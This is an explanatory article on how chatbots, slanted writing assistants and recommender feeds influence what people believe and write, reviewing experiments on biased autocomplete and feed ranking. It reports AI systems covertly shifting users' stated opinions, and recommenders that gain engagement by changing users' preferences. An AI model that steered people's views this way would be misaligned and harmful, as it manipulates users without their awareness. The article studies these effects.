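# How more capable AI systems could shape human thinking and self-expression

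## What kind of influence is this, and which AI systems could exert it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write and converse can affect what people think and how they express it. Most of these systems run on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Earlier software influenced people mainly by choosing what they saw. A recommender system, for example, ranks or selects existing posts or videos for each user. A language model can also supply the words a person sends, the reasons they weigh and the replies they get when they think aloud.

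### Where an AI can enter

Suppose an education authority plans a yearly standardised test for all ten-year-olds and invites public comment. Helen, a parent, has a free evening and a vague feeling that children already sit too many tests.

She first asks a chatbot what research has found about yearly testing, reads the summary, and probably never looks for what it leaves out. Then she types that her son slept badly before his last exam, and asks whether she is overreacting. The reply could harden her opposition, soften it, or give her a reason she hadn't thought of. When she begins to write, a writing assistant (a tool that suggests, drafts or edits text that a person will send or publish as their own) offers to finish her sentences, and she accepts a few. The next day another parent disagrees with her, and her email program suggests three replies.

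Nobody in this story tries to persuade Helen, and she approves every word. Her comment may still differ from the one she would have written alone, and it may be better, with sounder facts and a clearer case. No one can tell from the comment itself, because she never wrote the other version.

### How a language model produces text

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe a language model as a function that turns a string of words into a set of probabilities for the next word. If Helen has typed "Yearly tests put too much", the model might give "pressure" a probability of 60%, "stress" 15% and "marmalade" almost nothing. The software picks a word, usually a likely one, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Strictly, the units are tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The probability of a whole passage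 is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each word changes the odds for every word after it. Once the text contains "pressure", the next suggestion is more likely to be about anxious children than about the cost of the tests or the teaching time they take up.

The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers usually set in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which already tilts it towards common wording. In the second, developers train it to give good responses. They may show it ideal answers, reward it for matching answers known to be correct, or reward it for answers that a second model rates highly.

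Human taste enters training largely through that grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method of training on human ratings, people compare or score answers, the grader learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters' preferences overlap with what is accurate or wise, but they can differ from it. Some questions, such as whether ten-year-olds should sit a yearly test, have no answer key that could be used to correct the raters.

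The company that runs a chatbot can also steer it without retraining by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software sends to the model with every query. Two assistants built on the same model can therefore have different slants, and Helen would not normally see the instructions that caused the difference.

### Memory, personalisation and agents

A model's weights normally stay fixed while Helen chats with it. The model can follow the conversation because the software sends her earlier messages along with each new one. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then types only "10 more", which means nothing without the earlier request. With memory, the product also stores notes or past chats and adds relevant ones to the input in later conversations. Personalisation means using such information to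 adapt the output to the user. If Helen mentioned months ago that she used to teach, an assistant with memory could frame the case for or against testing in terms that appeal to a teacher.

An AI agent goes further by carrying out multi-step tasks and making choices on a person's behalf. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced agents for "ongoing responsibilities" in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). One product, called dots, has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working while the user is away, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). In the article's hypothetical example, a competitor launches a rival product after office hours, and the user phones the agent, which revises the launch plan and materials by morning. Helen could similarly hand over her evening's work, from reading the consultation papers to answering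 the other parents. She would choose few of the words herself and might never learn which facts the agent had left out.

### How many people use these systems, and for what

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by OpenAI's count, up from 700 million in July 2025. The 2025 figure slightly overstates the number of people because some have more than one account. Agents reach far fewer people. OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had over 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's total.

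The fullest account of what people do with ChatGPT comes from Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI. They used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. In July 2025, writing made up 24% of all messages and about 40% of work-related ones. Its share of all messages had fallen from 36% a year earlier, but total traffic had grown more than fivefold, so the number of writing messages had more than tripled. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so roughly 600 million a day were for writing. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to work with text they supplied, for instance by editing, translating or summarising it.

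The same study sorted messages by purpose. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and for some output or a completed task in 40%. In the other 11%, they expressed a view or feeling without requesting anything. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but at that volume this is still about 50 million messages a day.

OpenAI's newer publications don't give a directly comparable figure for writing, but *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that it remained one of the three leading uses of ChatGPT. September data in *Signals individual data* (2026) show that writing comes up more often at work than elsewhere. Creating written and visual materials was still the leading work use early in the year, though its share was falling, according to *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*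 (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

These usage breakdowns cover individual ChatGPT plans. They leave out accounts run by employers, other companies' chatbots and writing suggestions in email programs, so they understate how much writing involves AI.

### AI-mediated communication

Research on such writing began before ChatGPT. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defined the field's subject as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf to achieve a communication goal. Its examples included autocorrect and Gmail's suggested short replies.

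They classified such tools by how much the AI changes a message, in which medium, towards what goal and with how much supervision. A spelling checker changes little, and Helen can see each correction, whereas an agent could write and post her whole comment without her checking it. They also asked whether the AI serves the writer or the reader. The education authority might use a model to summarise thousands of comments, and an official would then read Helen's argument only in the model's words.

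Hancock and colleagues write that a suggestion may affect writers even if they reject it, because reading it brings certain words and ideas to mind. They cite a study by Hohenstein and Jung which found that suggested replies in text messaging were overly positive ("sounds great!"). People in conversation tend to match each other's language, so the cheerfulness could spread to a recipient who has never used the tool. Earlier research had also found that people who present themselves selectively online come to see themselves differently. Hancock and colleagues asked whether this would still happen when a machine had altered the self-presentation, but left the question open.

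Their definition excludes recommender systems, because they thought including them would make the field too broad to be useful. It also excludes conversation with an assistant, such as Siri, that isn't communicating on anyone's behalf. The definition therefore covers Helen's writing and her replies, but not her search for facts or her talk about her son. Evidence on those two uses comes from other research, including studies of reasoning, learning and persuasion.

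### Four different outcomes

Researchers in these fields measure different things, and a result for one does not automatically hold for another.

- What people write. Judges can rate the opinions in a text, or software can compare its wording with other texts. Readers can also report what they think of the writer, which is the approach of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).
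- What people believe. Researchers usually ask in a survey. An attitude shift is a measured change in a person's stated view, compared with a control group or with an earlier answer.
- How people reason while the AI is available. Here the interest lies in whether they question an answer, check it or simply adopt it. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, describe a move from producing material to deciding when to use AI, how to frame the task and whether the output is any good.
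- What people can do without it. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and set a test.

Helen could believe only that the tests are a nuisance, yet approve a sentence that calls them "harmful" because she is tired and the sentence reads well. Or she could submit an excellent comment and be unable to defend it at a school meeting a week later.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured the first two outcomes separately. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to argue for one side. The participants then completed a survey of their own attitudes, and a separate group of 500 judges assessed the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts and the participants' own attitudes. Without the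 survey, the study would have shown only that people accept an assistant's suggestions.

### How to read the experiments

People who choose to use AI differ from people who avoid it, perhaps in confidence, haste or how much they care about the task. Simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the AI. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the AI. The groups are then alike on average, apart from chance differences that statistics can account for, so a later difference between them suggests that the AI caused it.

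This protection applies only when comparing groups that were assigned at random. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use it as they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The paper reports that extensive use led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. But participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay and also more likely to end up neutral. The paper's editing tests avoid this weakness because models and humans revised the same set of essays.

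Preregistration helps guard against mistaking chance results for real effects. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan that states what they expect, how many people they will recruit and how they will analyse the results. A study of AI-assisted writing might measure tone, stance, length, creativity and a dozen other things. At the usual 5% threshold, an average of one in twenty comparisons will look significant even when the tool has no effect. Readers can use the plan to see which comparisons the researchers intended to make from the start. Abdulhai and colleagues state that they decided how to divide light and heavy users before analysing the results, and outsiders could check a statement like this against a public plan.

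Timing matters most for claims about belief. Participants in the social media experiment wrote their posts and then answered the survey in the same study, so the arguments were fresh in their minds, and some may have wanted to seem consistent with what they had just written. Either could produce a shift that fades within days, which only a later survey could detect. How firmly people hold a view probably matters too. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of word suggestions and gender bias, notes that counter-examples can move implicit biases for a short time but that lasting change is difficult. Weaker beliefs respond more readily to credible new information, and Helen's vague feeling about tests is closer to those.

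An experiment that gives people one session with an unfamiliar tool can also miss effects that build up over years of daily use. Tankelevitch and colleagues list the effects of prolonged use among the questions still to answer. The tools also differ between studies. Some suggest a single word at a time and others a whole paragraph, which may have more influence on the opinions people express. The models also become outdated quickly. The essay writers in the 2026 experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and Helen would have something far more capable.

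## How does it differ from the influence of a recommender system?

Helen's vague feeling that children sit too many tests may have come partly from social media. If her feed had shown her a run of angry posts about exams that month, a recommender system was influencing her before she opened the chatbot, even though other people wrote the posts. Large experiments on real users' feeds show how much software can influence people when it only selects what they see.

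### How a feed chooses what to show

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because xAI, the company behind its ranking software, has published a description of it. The process has four main steps:

1. The software collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform.
2. For each post, a model predicts how likely this user is to engage with it, for example by liking, replying or sharing.
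3. The software combines these probabilities into a score and puts the posts in order.
4. It records what the user does, and this history informs later predictions.

In simplified form, the score for one user and one post is:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

P is the predicted probability of a response and w is the weight given to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a calm explanation of the new tests has an 8% chance of a like from Helen and a 1% chance of a reply, while an angry post has a 4% chance of each. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the calm post scores 0.08 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.18 and the angry one scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.44, so Helen sees the angry post first. If likes and replies count equally, the calm post scores higher, 0.09 to 0.08. The weights affect what she reads about school tests even if nobody at the company has a view on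 the subject.

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response to a post, including whether a user would linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They also tested whether such predictions identify the posts people want. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts, which were presented in random order.

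The algorithm selected posts that were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side than the recent posts were, and its political posts left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet participants did not prefer its political posts to the recent ones. Re-sorting the posts by what people said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

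### Selecting text and writing it

A chatbot or writing assistant composes new text instead of choosing from existing items. In *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*, Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare traditional recommenders, which choose from a fixed catalogue, with newer ones that generate text. Several of the differences they describe also exist between a feed and the tools Helen used.

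| | Feed | Chatbot or writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | A selection of existing posts, in some order | Any text, including false claims and invented items |
| Apparent speaker | The account that posted | The AI, or the user who sends the text |
| Interaction | Clicks and likes affect later selections | The user can question the answer and ask for changes |
| Visibility to outsiders | Anyone can read a public post, but not see whose feeds it reached | Outsiders usually see neither the exchange nor the AI's share of the final text |
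| Objective | Mainly predicted engagement | Likely next words, then high ratings and correct answers |

**Outputs.** Both systems have an enormous number of possible outputs. A feed can pick and order ten posts out of 1,000 in about 10³⁰ ways, but it can only show Helen sentences that already exist, and probably nobody has written a post for a former teacher whose son slept badly before an exam. A language model can write one in seconds and adapt its subject, tone and style to her. Because it isn't limited to existing text, it can also make things up. Deldjoo and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that recommends a nonexistent beach resort.

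On a feed, a user can see that a post comes from a teaching union or a political party and take that into account. This is harder with a chatbot, which gives one even-toned answer whatever mixture of sources it draws on. A writing assistant puts its suggestions at the user's cursor, in a text that will carry the user's name. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written with an assistant that argued for one side, replaying each session to help them remember it. Writers often started judging suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. They did not notice the AI's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Live suggestions can also change a writer's views more than the same arguments presented as static text.

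A recommender system has to infer why someone scrolled past a post. A chatbot user can say exactly which part of an argument she doubts, and the chatbot can address that doubt in its next reply. This may correct a mistake of hers, or it may persuade her to drop a sound objection.

**Visibility.** With users' consent, researchers can copy a feed through a browser extension and read the posts those users saw. They can also collect chats with consent, but Helen's exchange about her son has no public copy, and another parent who asks the same question may get a different answer.

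Published code reveals less than it once did, even for feeds. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X's January 2026 release dropped "every single hand-engineered feature" in favour of a model that learns from users' past behaviour. Earlier versions openly favoured posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. Any such preference would now lie in the trained model, where a reader of the code cannot see it, and outsiders have the same difficulty with a chatbot.

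A recommender's ranking model learns mostly from what people do, such as click, while an AI system trained on human ratings learns from what people say about an answer after reading it. Those ratings are closer to responses to the survey questions that Milli and colleagues asked. Training on them may avoid some of the problems of optimizing for clicks, though raters can still prefer a less accurate answer.

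### What feed experiments have found

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of experiments with outside academics during the 2020 US election. The team recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months.

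People in that group spent much less time on the platforms, and their feeds changed a lot. On Facebook, material from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed, while posts with uncivil content fell by 43%. These figures come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The surveys found no significant change in political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

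Two companion experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users, in which a random group had posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups moved down their feeds. These posts made up 36.2% of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other users, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. In another experiment, described by Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023), removing reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. That experiment had about 23,000 participants.

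These results are evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking easily changes political views, but small effects remain possible. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 25 degrees on a 100-degree warmth scale, they could have missed an effect of just under 3 degrees. Politics also made up only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed.

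The timing may also have mattered. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that Meta had already introduced some of its strongest election safeguards by then. Thousands of users had joined very large groups, whose posts would also have filled a chronological feed.

Haugen's second point raises a general problem, which is that switching off an algorithm will not undo changes it has already made to whom a person follows. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, which switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

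Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm moved political opinion to the right. Those who switched to it were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

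An index of all such attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A shortage of participants does not explain this, because 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed, compared with 1,206 on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more political activists and far fewer news organisations. Users who switched to it began following conservative activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

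This explanation fits the data and would help account for the 2020 results, but it isn't certain. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. Opinions also changed mainly among Republicans and independents, on one platform in one summer.

Rearranging certain posts in a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of consenting users (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored political posts on eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension targeted posts that showed at least four of them.

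The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes to feeds in the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. When the extension moved these posts down, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a control group with an unaltered feed. When it added more of them, participants felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals at least three years of the long-term change in American attitudes.

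The confidence intervals for both results only just excluded zero. For the warmer group, the 95% interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less or more anger and sadness, depending on their group, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so it didn't measure how long the change in warmth lasted. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing.

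*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people saw either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative added posts from credible news organisations, and another moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down.

On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Affective polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so the result could be due to chance, but all five alternatives had effects in the same direction and the result is consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' findings. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and learned no more about the news, even with extra news in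 their feeds.

The effects in these experiments are small, and none of the studies followed people for years. But the researchers produced these effects by changing only which posts people saw and in what order.

### Can a feed change what people want?

In the example so far, Helen's interests are fixed and the feed predicts how she will respond. Some researchers have asked what happens if the feed changes her interests.

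*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. For example, inflammatory posts might drive moderate users away and leave a more uniform audience, or repeated exposure might change what the remaining users like.

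Training an algorithm only on the next click does not reward it for changing users in ways that improve its results later. Krueger and colleagues found that a routine technical decision, adding an outer layer of training, can remove this protection. The outer layer runs several copies of the algorithm, compares their results after a while and replaces the worst with copies of the best. This favours whatever worked over the longer period, including changes to users. In a simulated news feed, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further with the outer layer than without it, although the official goal was still to predict clicks.

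The researchers also tried moving the algorithms between separate simulated environments, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simple tests but not in the simulated feed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the incentive mathematically. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the chosen post as another list, xₜ. Engagement is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up:

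engagement at time t = uₜ · xₜ

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Helen's preferences are 0.8 for practical school news and 0.2 for angry commentary. A recommender that maximizes only today's engagement would show her the practical post. Now suppose a week of angry posts would change her preferences to 0.4 and 0.9. Compared with showing her practical posts throughout, a recommender that maximizes total engagement over many weeks would lose 0.6 in the first week by showing her angry posts, then gain 0.1 in each later week. From the eighth week, its total would be higher, because nothing is subtracted for changing Helen's preferences.

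In the team's simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-term recommender's users had therefore come to engage with things that were worth nothing to them at first.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences, or from the preferences they would have developed if shown randomly chosen posts. Its engagement score was somewhat lower, at 5.28, but it scored 6.21 when judged by users' original preferences. Keeping people's tastes fixed is not a sensible goal either, as the researchers acknowledge, because people often change their minds for good reasons.

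These users were simulated, and the team had designed them so that a recommender would do better by changing them. Real people may not respond the same way, and in 2022 nobody had measured how often real recommenders cause unwanted changes. The users of X who kept following activists the algorithm had introduced show that a feed can affect later choices, but not that the algorithm did better as a result or that anyone at the company intended it.

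Even so, a feed can do more than select information, because what it selects can change the user's preferences, which then guide its next selection.

### Where the two kinds of influence overlap

Feeds also affect what people write. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* (2023), a review of research on online behaviour, describes a loop in which people seek attention and status, and so repeat whatever the algorithm rewards. If Helen posts a careful paragraph about testing and gets three likes, then posts a furious sentence and gets sixty, she may well write her next post like the second.

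If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, journalists and politicians might write differently to reach their audience. Stray and colleagues think this could matter more than the direct effect on readers, but they say their design could not measure it. Other experiments that change only what participants see will mostly miss it too.

Recommender systems and language models are also merging. X's ranking model is based on Grok, xAI's language model, and Stray and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose posts for one of their feeds. Many chatbots, in turn, now search before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, one component finds relevant documents and a language model then writes a reply from them. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that errors can build up across these steps, because even a good language model cannot make up for a poor search.

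When Helen asked what research had found about yearly tests, the search might have ranked an important study too low, or the model might have read the study and left it out of the summary. She would see the same answer in both cases.

Marc Torrens, who teaches at the Spanish business school Esade, expects language models to become a conversational layer on top of existing recommenders. The recommender would still rank the content, and the language model would present it. He warns in Esade's *The battle for our attention and the risk of the ‘filter bubble’* that this could make narrow selections more persuasive, although it could also add context and introduce people to views they would not otherwise encounter.

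Some of the differences are matters of degree. Helen can give a chatbot more information than she can give a feed, and get an answer sooner, but both respond to her. Private chats are harder for outsiders to study than feeds, although they need permission or the company's help to study either.

The objectives of chatbots and recommender systems may also become more similar. Krueger and colleagues note that training on human feedback could create the same incentive as training on clicks, since a system can earn better ratings by making people easier to please. Raters usually judge one answer or one conversation, which limits how much the training can reward effects that appear later. A company that trained its chatbot on months of return visits, or sold advertising inside its answers, would have an objective much like a feed's.

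Language models differ in kind from recommender systems because they can write new text for one person. A feed can show a particular user a persuasive argument only if someone has already made it, whereas a language model can compose one from what the user has just said. Products that combine search with generation can do this too, regardless of how they rank search results.

AI writing assistants also differ in kind from recommender systems because they can supply the words a user presents as their own. A feed can reward Helen for sounding angry, but she still has to decide what to say and how to say it. A writing assistant can make both decisions for her, and the education authority will read the result as her opinion.

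## Can a writing assistant change what its user believes?

A user who accepts a suggested sentence they would not have written may shift their opinion to match it. In experiments published in 2023 and 2026, researchers gave people writing assistants with a deliberate slant and then surveyed their views. Participants' answers moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants did not notice the slant.

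### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large test. Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone (507 people), with an assistant that favoured social media (508) or with one that criticised it (491).

The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI model released before ChatGPT. When a participant stopped typing for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared letter by letter at the end of their text. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or keep typing.

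The slant came from hidden instructions. The software added a line to the start of each participant's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The model still tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

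Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, calling it bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Participants who wrote with either assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured.

Convenience explains some of this effect. Participants earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, so they had a reason to finish quickly, and the assistant had the largest effect on posts written in under 160 seconds. But it also affected the posts of people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. They wrote the rest jointly with the assistant, typically by starting a sentence and letting it finish.

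The survey came after the writing, and the researchers did not put the main question first, so that its purpose would be less obvious. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% did. Jakesch and colleagues express such differences as an effect size, d:

d = (average answer with the assistant − average answer without it) ÷ standard deviation

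The favourable assistant had an effect of 0.22 on users' stated beliefs and the critical one had an effect of 0.19, each in the assistant's direction. The effect on the opinions in their posts was about 0.5. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the opinions in the posts seem to have moved more than twice as far as the stated beliefs.

An effect of 0.2 is small by the usual standards of psychology, but it is larger than the 0.12 by which seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved an index of political attitudes. The two results are not directly comparable, because the feed covered many subjects over a summer, while the assistant dealt with one question that came up again minutes later.

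Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end of the task what they had thought beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The recalled views differed between the groups by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people may have misremembered their earlier view after writing with the assistant. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but the study cannot show how much any one person's opinion changed.

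### Later experiments on contested issues

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested more topics and dealt with several of these weaknesses in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before they started. Everyone then completed a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones.

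People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the scale ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". The shift is about an eighth of the distance between a firm no and a firm yes. It could move someone halfway from "not sure" to the next point on the scale, but it would not turn a committed opponent of testing into a supporter.

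The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the information it supplied cannot fully account for the result.

Dolan reports that about 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and that their views shifted too. This finding needs some care because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of them. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position than average, and comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would understate the effect. They may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

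The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four subjects:

- the death penalty
- voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes
- genetically modified organisms
- fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas.

This time the assistant used GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the subject. When one participant began "In my view", for instance, the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not move. This is stronger evidence than a difference between the groups' final opinions, because it shows that the same people changed their stated opinions.

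### What people noticed, and whether warnings helped

Few people in these experiments recognised the slant. In the 2023 study, only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Most participants also thought the assistant was knowledgeable. Science News reports that in the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

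In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they began to write and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes, a result that Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers had expected that knowing about the slant would help people resist it, partly because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

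Warnings about AI can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments in a medical context, where warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias. One possible reason for the difference is that a medical decision can be wrong, so people warned about errors can check for them. The suggestion about the death penalty contained an argument that many lawyers would make. A reader who checked it would find nothing false, because the slant came from which arguments the assistant included and left out.

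A message that arrives after the person has written the essay also comes too late to change it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need help at the moment a suggestion appears, but her team has not yet shown that such help works.

### Writing by reacting

The surveys show that opinions moved, but not what happened while people were writing. Bhat and colleagues, whose team includes Jakesch and Naaman, looked at this in their interviews with 19 writers. They compared what they heard with a standard account of writing without AI, which the researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes developed. In that account, a writer:

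1. comes up with an idea, usually by searching their memory
2. turns it into language
3. writes it down
4. judges the result.

The writers in the interviews began by thinking about their own lives. One thought about friends made during the pandemic, and another about a spouse who had lost friends over political arguments online. Once suggestions began to appear, however, the writers often started by judging those instead. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing and divide it into three stages.

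**Attention capture.** A suggestion appeared whenever a writer paused for a second or two, which is when people think about what to say next. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Another typed as fast as possible to keep suggestions from appearing.

The logs from the 2023 experiment are consistent with this. After removing incomplete and unusual records, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions, including 462 by people who wrote alone. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Based on the pauses of people who wrote alone, the same software would have shown them suggestions for about 72 seconds. The researchers conclude that writers with an assistant spent at least the difference of nearly 40 seconds reading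 and judging its text.

Many writers then kept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it or if it did not contradict what they had planned to say. It is much easier for a suggestion to meet that standard than to be the point the writer most wants to make. One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

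Good prose made writers more likely to accept a suggestion. Some took it as a sign of expertise, and two came to trust the assistant enough to press tab before reading the whole suggestion. Three others found the assistant a constant nuisance because its opinions or style did not match theirs.

Finally, writers personalised the text by shortening it, replacing words or adding examples from their own lives, but they usually kept its main idea. One participant accepted the assistant's general statement that social media connects people, then wrote about personal experience to explain how.

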